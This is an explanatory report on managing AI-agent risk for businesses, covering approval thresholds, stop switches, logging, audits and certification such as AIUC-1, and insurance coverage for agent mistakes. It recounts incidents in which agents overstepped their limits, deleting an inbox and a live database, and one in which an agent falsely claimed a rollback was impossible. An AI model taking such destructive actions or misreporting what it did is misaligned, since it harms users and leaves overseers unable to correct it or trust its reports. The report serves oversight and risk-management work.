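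When two actions would do the same job, the agent should take the one the business can reverse. It can save an order as a draft, buy a refundable ticket, or move a file to a holding folder. The risk score for agents in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the other risk factors by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Reversible options often cost more, and they can be reversed only for a limited time. The wholesaler may be able to cancel the order for pans this afternoon but not after the lorry leaves.

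### When to ask a person

IMDA updated its framework to version 1.5 on 20 May 2026. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes one of the new examples, an agent that handles internal IT requests at the software company Dayos. The agent resets passwords without approval, and the company audits those actions every two weeks. For moderately risky problems that are only partly reversible, the agent proposes a fix and waits for a person to approve. It can't change anyone's access permissions at all.

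The wholesaler could divide its agent's work in the same way. The amounts here are only illustrative.

| Action | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| Compare prices or draft an order | Act alone |
| Place an order under $5,000 that the wholesaler can cancel for 24 hours | Act alone within the daily limit, with a person checking a sample each week |
| Place a larger order, or one that the wholesaler can't cancel | Propose the order and wait for approval |
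| Change a supplier's bank details or delete purchasing records | Nothing, because its credentials don't allow it |

A business shouldn't require approval for everything an agent does, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The problem is older in hospitals, where a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. These figures don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless and many of the alerts irrelevant. But someone who has rightly approved 50 requests is poorly prepared to notice one they should refuse. IMDA warns about this alert fatigue and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

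Fewer and better requests help with both. If the wholesaler's agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes a minute to read, the reviewer spends more than three hours on them and will soon start to skim. Five requests at ten minutes each would take less than an hour. Each request should show the consequence of approving it. A buyer might well approve "500 units, pan, 28 cm" but would probably question the same order shown as "12,000 pans, 30 months' sales, $480,000". The ordering system should calculate those figures from its own records, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

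Tencent's coding agent, another example in version 1.5, explains complicated commands in plain English. It also asks again about a suspicious command even if the user has approved it before. IMDA recommends auditing the human reviewers too. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* lists how often they override the agent as one of the suggested measures. A low override rate could mean a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. A business could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a fake request that any attentive person would refuse.

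Human approval prevents expensive mistakes that the reviewer can recognise from the information on the screen. It adds wage costs and delay, and Xu and colleagues argue that it is worthwhile only if it avoids more loss than it costs. It does little to stop an agent that acts without asking, so permissions come first.

### When something goes wrong

A usable trace records each command and its result. It shows how far the damage has spread, though it doesn't prevent the first loss. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and notes how hard it was to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. The business should store the trace where the agent can't edit or delete it. It also has to pay for storage and control who can read the trace, which may contain customers' personal details.

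Yue's case also shows why an agent needs a reliable off switch. By her account, she couldn't stop hers from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. A business should be able to cancel the agent's credentials in the payment system and the database, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Some stops should be automatic. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally among the lessons of that case. For the wholesaler, this might mean suspending the agent if it places more orders in ten minutes than it normally places in a day. False alarms will interrupt some good work and leave tasks half finished, but that usually does less harm than letting the agent continue. The employee on duty should have the authority to stop it without asking a manager.

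A business should stop the agent before trying to undo the damage. Knight's technicians attempted a repair first and spread the fault to seven more servers. A business also needs to know beforehand that it can restore its data, and it shouldn't rely on the agent to tell it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database, then generated a message saying that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Regular practice restorations take staff time, and keeping backups with a second company costs money, but they would have let PocketOS recover in a few hours instead of losing a weekend.

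The business then has to notify people quickly, because most remedies weaken with time. A manufacturer may agree to cancel an order before it packs the pans, but probably won't once it has shipped them. The bank may still be able to stop a payment, and the provider needs to know in case the same fault is affecting other customers. Inside the business, alerts should go to a named person whose job includes acting on them, rather than to a group, as Knight's 97 emails did. Notifying outsiders can be embarrassing, and a careless message may read like an admission of fault, so it helps to draft the message in advance.

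Reconciliation, the last step, means comparing the agent's actions with the original requests and with the money that left the account. It catches mistakes too small or too slow to trigger an alarm, such as a supplier who charges for 24 pans and delivers 20. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had entered it. Even a crude one would have shown the difference within seconds. A daily comparison is enough for most businesses, though it takes staff time even when nothing is wrong. Software can do most of the matching, but the model that placed the orders might repeat its misunderstanding if it also checks them.

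### What official guidance adds

Singapore's framework covers much of the same ground and adds an earlier stage, in which the agent is introduced gradually. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and to low-risk systems, with no connections to outside tools. It used that period to build central logging and test its defences. The wholesaler could run a comparable trial for a month, with the agent drafting orders and a buyer placing them. It would get little benefit from the agent that month, but it would learn how often the buyer had to correct the drafts.

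Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that version 1.5 of the framework also addresses agents supplied by third parties, where most small businesses will get theirs. IMDA advises checking whether the supplier offers narrow credentials and logs of the agent's actions. If the supplier doesn't, the business should find another product or give the agent less to do.

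IMDA's framework is guidance, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate. A wholesaler that ignores the framework breaks no law by doing so, although a third party who suffers a loss might cite it as evidence of what a careful business would have done. By contrast, a broker that omits a check required by Rule 15c3-5 can be fined even if it loses no money.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started later and has concentrated on the technical groundwork. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the programme, launched in February, covers how agents work together, how they identify themselves and how to secure them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its early work includes meetings to hear from banks, health-care organisations and schools, and a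 concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation.

Many of the controls above depend on identity. IMDA points out that today's systems usually grant fixed permissions to a single user. They work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or starts other agents to help it. A common standard could make it much easier to issue a credential limited to one task, a maximum amount and a set time, though the business would still have to choose the task and the amount.

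### Where the comparison with trading fails

A share order has a price, a quantity and a market price to compare it with, so a simple rule can reject a bad order in a fraction of a second without any information about the trader's strategy. Much of this also applies to the wholesaler's order, which has a quantity and a price, because the sales records show what is normal.

Many of the jobs that people give agents have no equivalent of a reference price. A price check can't show that a hotel is too far from the beach or that an advertising campaign is dull. At PocketOS, the command to delete a test volume had the same form as the command to delete the live one, so telling them apart required knowing what the volume contained. A business can sometimes add the missing information, for example by labelling live databases and blocking the deletion of anything with that label. Where it can't, it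 has to use a person's judgement, narrow the agent's role or accept some bad results.

Knight's fault was also unusually visible because the code repeated the same error millions of times. A check on volume or duplicates would have caught it early. An agent may make one mistake that looks like normal work, such as promising a customer a replacement under an expired warranty, and then handle the next hundred customers correctly. Limits on spending and speed don't help with a single plausible error, but they do limit how many times it is repeated.

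Brokers have another advantage because their orders reach an exchange through a few connections where they can install a check. A business's agent may be able to send email, edit files, make payments and fill in forms on any website. IMDA notes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. Such an agent can accept a supplier's terms by email, and a $50,000 limit in the payment system won't stop it. The business can close some of these routes by giving the agent a few specific tools instead of a browser, but the agent can then do fewer of the jobs it was bought for.

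## What can an audit or certificate show?

An audit can show that a provider follows certain procedures, or that its agent passed certain tests on a given date, but it can't guarantee that the agent will choose well for a particular customer. Buyers still need audits because, although they can set their own spending limits, they usually can't inspect the system they are buying.

### Three kinds of audit

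People use "audit" to mean a review of an organisation's procedures, a test of an agent's behaviour, or a reconstruction of events after a loss. A provider can do well on one and badly on another, so a buyer should ask which one the provider means.

The procedural kind is the most common. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data, using criteria from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For the kitchenware wholesaler, a SOC 2 report might show that only a few engineers can change the purchasing agent's instructions, but it probably wouldn't show that the agent confuses cases with single pans. The provider can leave out the part of SOC 2 that covers whether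 a system processes transactions accurately. The AICPA is taking comments on revised criteria until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and KPMG expects the revision to cover AI.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires them to assess the risks, assign responsibility for them and keep improving their methods. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the firms that issue the certificates, including on skills and independence, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. These rules make the certificate better evidence of good management. But a provider can be well managed and still have an agent that over-orders, as long as it has a process for finding and fixing the fault. Before Knight Capital's router failed, the firm's own reviews had found that its controls were working.

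An auditor can test an agent's behaviour by giving it prepared tasks and recording what it does. The wholesaler could have someone count the agent's mistakes on 200 sample orders that mix cases with single items. The result applies to that agent with the instructions and tools it had in the test, and may not hold if any of these change.

Investigators reconstruct an incident by working backwards from the loss, as the SEC did when it traced Knight's trades to one server. An AI model may act differently each time, so replaying the incident can show how often the mistake occurs but may not reproduce it. Since the model's own explanation is weak evidence too, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, recommends in its *Response to Consultation* that investigators rely on records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. These records are available only if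 the business logged them at the time.

| Kind of audit | Buyer's question | Insurer's question | Court's question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of procedures | Who can change the agent or see our data? | Is this company careful enough to insure? | Did the company take reasonable precautions and follow them? |
| Test of behaviour | How often does the agent fail at work like ours? | How likely are claims, and how large? | Did the company know of this weakness, or should it have known? |
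| Reconstruction | What must change before we restart the agent? | Does the policy cover this loss? | What caused the loss, and who was responsible? |

In a US negligence case, following an industry standard is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. A test report can also count against the company that commissioned it if it identified a fault that the company didn't fix.

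### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, combines a review of procedures with tests of behaviour. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to offer standards, audits and insurance together. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which many software buyers now expect from their suppliers.

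The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas:

- Data and privacy, including keeping one customer's data away from another's.
- Security, including resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.
- Safety, which covers harmful answers and work outside the agent's purpose.
- Reliability, which covers false statements and unsafe use of tools.
- Accountability, including logs, plans for failures and a named person to approve each important change.
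- Society, which covers misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

The reliability requirements matter most for agents that spend money. A provider has to stop its agent from taking unauthorised actions, and the expected controls include transaction caps and limits on how often the agent can act. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control. AIUC also makes it optional to let users pause or stop the agent. A buyer who considers either essential has to check for it separately.

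The assessment begins with choosing which agents to include. According to an article by the audit firm Schellman for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, and the process takes four to eight weeks. An auditor reviews the evidence for the controls. AIUC then tests the agent with more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, which are deliberate attempts to make it misbehave (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that makes audit software, says the scenarios are based on real incidents. In one of AIUC's examples, the tester tries to get an agent to issue a refund it has no authority to give.

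An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must be retested at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company whose customer-service agent is certified.

If the 5,000 simulations were a random sample of an agent's ordinary work and it passed every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At 200 tasks a day, that would mean a failure roughly every eight days. But the simulations are attacks spread over many kinds of risk, so even a perfect score gives limited information about how reliably the agent handles routine orders.

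The tests are also better at finding an agent that exceeds its authority than one that uses its authority badly. When the wholesaler's agent orders 500 cases of pans from an approved supplier, it uses the right tool for the right purpose. A low enough transaction cap would block the order. Otherwise, the best chance of catching the mistake is a requirement that outside testers check any further risks the provider has listed for its own agent. They would look for confusion over pack sizes, or for long drives to the beach in the case of the family on holiday, only if those risks were on the list.

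### What a certificate covers

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, lists Fin, Harvey (legal software), Cursor (coding) and Lovable (app building) among those with certified agents. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, announced its certificate on 18 November 2026 and said it was the first such platform to earn one (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

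Each certificate applies only to particular agents. KPMG's covers aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise, so it isn't evidence about any other agent KPMG might use. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

The vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The security executive Lenny Zeltser (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*) therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also tells them to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

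Even a certificate with a well-chosen scope does not cover the customer's own systems. In the PocketOS case, a certificate for Cursor's coding agent would not have removed the stray token or delayed the deletion at Railway. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a provider's certificate does not show that a bank has set up the agent properly, so the bank has to assess its own installation.

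### The company behind the standard also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It has a commercial interest in certifying many agents, and it acknowledged its interest in outside audits in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The standard calls for tests by "expert third parties", and AIUC is independent of the vendor whose agent it tests, but not of the certification that the tests support. According to Schellman's article, AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them, so it may judge repairs it recommended.

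Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Those payments contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. This argument is serious because an accountant who approves a weak SOC 2 report may suffer little when the client later has a breach, whereas an insurer that approves a weak agent has to pay claims. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents the link to insurance through Lloyd's of London as changing incentives across the audit market.

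The argument is weaker if someone else pays most of the claims. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not bear the full risk. Its commission grows with sales, at least until heavy losses lead the insurer to end the partnership. If a certified company buys no insurance, AIUC loses only some reputation when that company's agent makes mistakes.

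The outside auditors provide a partial check. AIUC accredited the first, Schellman, in February 2026. Sensiba, itself an auditor, also lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI offers an audit of the operational controls too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). But these firms review controls while AIUC runs the tests, and the vendor chooses its auditor, which gives an auditor that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient.

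An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less. A group of insurers or large buyers could do the same for software agents by assigning the auditors and paying for a sample of repeat tests.

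In October 2026, the AICPA, which has more experience of supervising auditors than AIUC, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), so a buyer can get evidence about the company and its agent together. The partnership does not by itself separate AIUC's testing from its insurance business.

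### Why fire insurers paid for a laboratory

Kvist's favourite precedents come from insurance, and the closest is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1893 the many electric lights at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago worried fire insurers, and William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, came to examine the wiring. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory in Chicago with money from insurers' associations.

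Insurers paid for product testing because they bore the loss. If a cheap switch burned down a shop, the fire insurer compensated the shopkeeper, and the switch's manufacturer might never hear of it. An insurer couldn't tell a safe switch from a dangerous one by looking. Testing every product alone would have been expensive, and it would also have helped competitors, since a switch that is safe in one building is safe in the buildings they insure. Insurers solved both problems by sharing the cost of testing.

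No general US law requires a toaster to carry the UL mark, but toasters became hard to sell without it because city inspectors relied on it and large shops came to expect it. The National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules first issued in 1897, called for approved equipment. Cities adopted the code, and their inspectors generally accepted UL's listing as approval. Federal workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by a recognised laboratory, such as UL or one of its competitors.

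AIUC-1 has some of this support. KPMG says more than 250 security leaders from large US companies belong to the consortium that helps shape it. These leaders can ask their suppliers for certificates. But agents have no equivalent of the city inspector who can refuse to let a building connect to the power supply.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also holds up UL as an example for AI insurers. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC. The comparison favours a standard that insurers support, but it gives less support to AIUC's structure, because many competing fire insurers backed UL and UL did not sell fire insurance. UL did come to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, so payment by the company under test doesn't necessarily ruin a certification mark's credibility.

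### When the agent changes

A toaster doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but the manufacturer may use a cheaper cord in later ones. UL therefore keeps a description of each design it approves and sends inspectors to factories, often unannounced, to check that the products still match it. Without those visits, the UL mark would be evidence only about the sample that UL tested.

An agent can change after the customer has bought it. The provider may replace the model for all its customers overnight or rewrite the instructions to fix a complaint. The wholesaler may connect the agent to a new supplier's ordering system without telling anybody. Kovrr's *Change Control for AI Records That Survive an Audit* points out that the company hosting a model can also change it after a business has checked the system that uses it, and that internal approval processes can't catch changes started outside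 the business.

The AIUC-1 standard requires a certified company to record which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a material change to the main instructions or a 10% shift in test performance. The company must test these changes internally before release. Outside testing happens quarterly, so a company that switches models the day after a test could run the new version for nearly three months before an outsider examines it.

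In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended a stricter approach for banks. A bank would repeat the affected tests whenever the agent's model, tools, permissions, memory or spending authority changed. If the change took the agent outside its approved limits, the bank would reconsider its approval before letting the agent do more. Repeating every test after each change would be safer in principle, but it would be slow and expensive, and providers might delay fixing known faults to protect their certificates.

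Somebody then has to decide which changes are large enough to matter. This has proved difficult in aviation, where a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can often amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s, although the aircraft had larger engines and new flight-control software. One crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and investigators found that the software had contributed to both crashes. Congress then told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to re-examine its rules for changed aircraft. The FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) shows that a committee the agency set up in 2024 was still adding to its recommendations in 2026.

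Checking for changes can be easier with software than with aircraft or toasters. A certificate could list the model version, the tools and a digital fingerprint of the instructions, and the customer's system could compare these with the running agent every morning. AIUC suggests that an audit record identify the tested configuration, the test date, any unresolved findings and whether the approval is still in force. If the certificate and the agent didn't match, the wholesaler would know that the old test results might no longer apply, though not whether the agent had become worse. The comparison works only if the model's host discloses its changes.

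### Do certified systems cause fewer losses?

It is too early to know whether certified agents lead to fewer insurance claims. The AIUC-1 standard appeared in mid-2025 and its first accredited auditor started work in 2026, so certified agents have had little time to build up a claims record. The case for the standard rests mainly on what it tests. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much work each agent did and how much money it controlled, since a certified agent that only interviews staff will cause fewer bad purchases than an uncertified one that buys stock.

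Older schemes offer better evidence. Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate requires five basic computer-security controls, such as prompt software updates and limits on user access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. Some of that difference probably arises because companies that apply for a security certificate are likely to be more careful than those that don't, so the effect of the controls themselves could be much smaller.

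Car crash tests provide stronger evidence that a test of behaviour can predict real harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, compared its side-impact ratings with deaths on the road. In 2011 it reported that drivers of vehicles rated "good" were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of vehicles rated "poor". It adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight, so careful drivers choosing safer cars are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The test also closely resembles the accident, since both involve something heavy hitting the side of a car. A simulated attack on a purchasing agent is much less similar to an ordinary error by that agent, such as ordering the wrong number of pans.

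Anaesthesia offers a successful example of reconstruction. Starting in 1985, doctors in the Closed Claims Project studied the files of finished malpractice cases from many insurers. They found that patients had often suffered brain damage or died because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen, and that better monitoring could have prevented many of these injuries. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths, though monitoring equipment and training were improving at the same time. No single hospital had enough cases to see the pattern, and a provider that investigates only its own agent's failures also has too few.

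## Will insurers cover an agent's mistakes?

Insurers will cover some of an agent's mistakes, mainly those that lead an outsider to sue the company that uses or supplies the agent. They are much less likely to compensate a business for a bad purchase made by its own agent. A business with ordinary policies may not learn which mistakes those policies cover until it makes a claim, because insurers wrote most of the wording before agents existed.

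### Which policy might pay

A typical business has three policies that might apply. The examples below are illustrations, and wording varies between insurers.

| Policy | What it normally covers | An agent's mistake it might cover | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Break-ins, data breaches and the cost of recovering from them | A criminal hijacks the agent and steals customers' records | The agent deletes the records itself, using a valid password |
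| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Customers' claims over faulty services or advice | A family sues the travel start-up over flights on the wrong weekend | The start-up loses money but nobody sues it |
| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, damage to physical property, and a few other harms such as libel | An agent that runs a building's heating lets the pipes freeze, and they flood the shop next door | The outsider's loss is purely financial, or the damage is to electronic data |

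None of these policies would normally help the kitchenware wholesaler that lost $900,000 when its agent ordered cases instead of single pans. Nobody broke into its systems, nobody sued it, and the pans are undamaged. The wholesaler could claim against the agent's provider, whose professional liability insurer might pay, but only up to the $60,000 the provider owes under the contract.

Insurers have good reason to avoid covering unwanted stock ordered by an agent. A wholesaler with such cover could place large, risky orders, keep the profit if the stock sold, and blame the agent if it didn't. The insurer would have to distinguish a misread quantity from a bad guess about demand. A log showing that a buyer asked for 500 pans and the agent ordered 12,000 would settle the question, but many instructions are less specific.

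The PocketOS deletion falls into a different coverage gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are worded on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. The PocketOS agent used a valid credential. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, so a company like PocketOS would need to check whether "failure" includes software carrying out a command from the company's own agent. If the car-rental companies had sued PocketOS over their lost bookings, its professional liability policy would have been the more natural one to claim on.

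Even under that policy, cover can be disputed. Chubb, a large insurer, advises buyers to check whether an AI error falls within their policy's definition of "professional services". Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, suggested in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that businesses with errors and omissions cover may be able to claim for some wrong chatbot answers. Chubb also warns that when one incident involves several policies, the dispute may be over which of them should pay.

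Consumers have even less cover. Ordinary travel insurance pays for listed events such as illness, and an agent booking the wrong weekend is not usually among them.

### From silent cover to exclusions

Much of this uncertainty comes from silent cover, where an older policy may pay for AI losses only because it neither names nor excludes them. According to the law firm Fenwick, businesses have traditionally relied on cyber policies for data breaches involving AI and on professional policies for software errors. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) also lists public liability policies and those that protect company directors.

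If a policy doesn't mention software agents, that can help the policyholder, because US courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. But the business may have to sue to get cover, so it can't rely on that cover when planning. The insurer has collected no premium for the risk and may not know how many of its customers run agents.

Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI from cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for the US market, released optional exclusions for general liability policies. The main form, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. A second form, CG 40 48, excludes only the advertising claims, according to Agent Liability EU's *AI policy exclusions* (2026), an anonymous guide. ISO defines generative AI as a system trained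 on data with the "ability to create content or responses", which is broad enough to include the language model inside a purchasing agent.

These forms barely change the wholesaler's cover, since general liability insurance never covered its kind of loss. Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more. Major insurers have filed for "absolute" exclusions, which would bar any claim resulting from the use of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Agent Liability EU ranks a form from the insurer W.R. Berkley among the broadest because it extends to professional and directors' policies. An absolute exclusion could make a professional policy almost worthless to a travel start-up whose whole product is a booking agent. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed.

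Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, have added wording to confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. They seem to regard AI as a new cause of losses they already understand. But these policies may have a lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might receive at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

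### The policies now on sale

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly includes AI losses. Some insurers add it to existing policies. CFC, for example, is adding AI wording to its professional, technology and cyber policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Others sell a separate AI policy, usually with a narrower scope.

Armilla, a start-up, arranges separate policies through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. *Affirmative AI Liability Insurance* names Chaucer as one of the insurers. The policies cover legal fees and compensation when someone sues the insured business over a faulty AI system. Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's chatbot error if the chatbot had performed far enough below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error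 policies*.

That condition seriously restricts coverage. Suppose a company and its insurer expect a chatbot to answer 95% of questions correctly, and it does. One of its wrong answers misleads a grieving passenger, who sues the company and wins. Because the chatbot performed as expected, the insurer may owe nothing. A purchasing agent that gets 98% of orders right but makes one enormous mistake raises the same problem.

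Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), has offered aiSure since 2018. aiSure can back an AI company's guarantee that its product will reach a stated level of performance. This suits measurable work such as detecting fraud, where both sides can count the errors, but a guarantee about choosing hotels would be much harder to write.

AIUC tests and certifies agents and also offers insurance for them. Its policies are for companies that sell agents and companies that use them, and the price depends partly on how safe the agent appears to be. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance through AIUC after its agents were certified. According to Fortune (2025), such a policy could cover, for example, a sales agent that exposes personal information or a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules. Neither example involves a purchase, so they don't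 show how the insurer would treat one that was authorised but wrong.

Coverage limits are still modest for a large company. Armilla raised its maximum to $25 million per organisation in January 2026, according to Smart Insurance AI (2026), an anonymous blog. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on separate AI policies at $50 million. Either amount would be ample for a small business. Before buying, the wholesaler should ask whether the policy covers its own losses as well as claims by others, whether a single mistake can trigger it, and whether it excludes faults in the underlying model.

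There seems to be no public record of an insurer paying a claim for an agent's bad decision. Insurers may have paid some privately, since settlements are often confidential. The policies are also new, and liability claims can take years. A buyer can't be sure what a policy's wording means until courts and claims handlers have applied it to real losses.

### A plan for a larger market

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues published the most detailed plan so far for insuring agents. The plan's 37 authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. Four work for AIUC, including the lead author and two of its founders, and AIUC would profit from much of what the plan recommends. The other authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

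The plan has eight parts:

- A shared database of incidents, near misses and insurance claims, with details that identify companies removed.
- Research into events that could hit many policyholders at once, with estimates of the cost.
- Technical standards that insurers can use as a minimum requirement.
- Consistent policy wording, so that buyers can compare products and courts can settle what the terms mean.
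- Closer examination of applicants, including tests of the agent and questions about who supervises it.
- Prices that reflect the particular agent and how much the customer uses it.
- Checks throughout the policy year, because an agent can change long before renewal.
- Emergency help to stop a misbehaving agent, followed by an investigation that the other parts can learn from.

The parts of the plan depend on each other. For example, an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for faulty models unless a standard requires the customer to keep logs that show where the fault was. The plan is therefore hard to start, because each part is less useful until the others exist. Competition makes it harder, because an insurer with good claims data can price better than its rivals and so has little reason to share. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes so fast that old data loses its value within months,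 so hoarding it brings little lasting advantage.

Agents are also hard to insure because they change quickly. An insurer normally sets a price from years of past claims and keeps the policy unchanged until renewal. With agents, those claims may come from models nobody uses any more, and a customer may give its agent new powers a month after buying the policy. Careful businesses may also refuse to pay a price based on average risk, which would leave the insurer with the careless ones.

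In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy corporate insurance, more than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. About two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though they may not do so in practice.

### Where the figures come from

The plan's best-known claim is that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in silent cover. The figure comes from a 2026 fact sheet by Aon, which earns money by arranging insurance and employs three of the plan's authors. Trout and colleagues don't explain how Aon measured it, and an exposure that insurers don't track is hard to measure. It is plausible that most of the exposure is in silent cover, since few businesses have bought affirmative cover, but the 90% figure deserves little weight.

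They also say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of "deployments", but elsewhere describe the same figure as a share of the market in which businesses pay to connect their software to models. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave the three companies 77%, with Anthropic first at 32%. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) says the survey behind it had 150 respondents. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) gives a similar total, about 76%, but puts OpenAI far ahead at 55% and Anthropic at only 7%. The two sources differ on which company's failure would do the most damage, but both show that three companies supplied most of the market in 2025, which is the part of the claim that matters to an insurer.

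Another figure looks like a mistake. Trout and colleagues say that business spending on advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Menlo Ventures, their apparent source, reports a rise from $11.5 billion to $37 billion, which is 3.2 times as much, or growth of about 220%.

The forecast of policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 reflects its authors' belief about what is achievable if the industry carries out the plan, and isn't derived from a model. Reaching even $1 billion would mean multiplying today's highest limit by 20 in about four years. A large company could reach that amount by buying layers of cover from many insurers, as it does for other big risks, but each insurer would need to be confident that a claim on its layer wouldn't coincide with claims on all its other AI policies.

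Many insurers are less worried than the plan suggests they should be. In a survey of members of the Lloyd's market, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing agents. But the two surveys covered different companies, and a system can be adequate without being mature, so the insurers may be less mistaken than the comparison implies.

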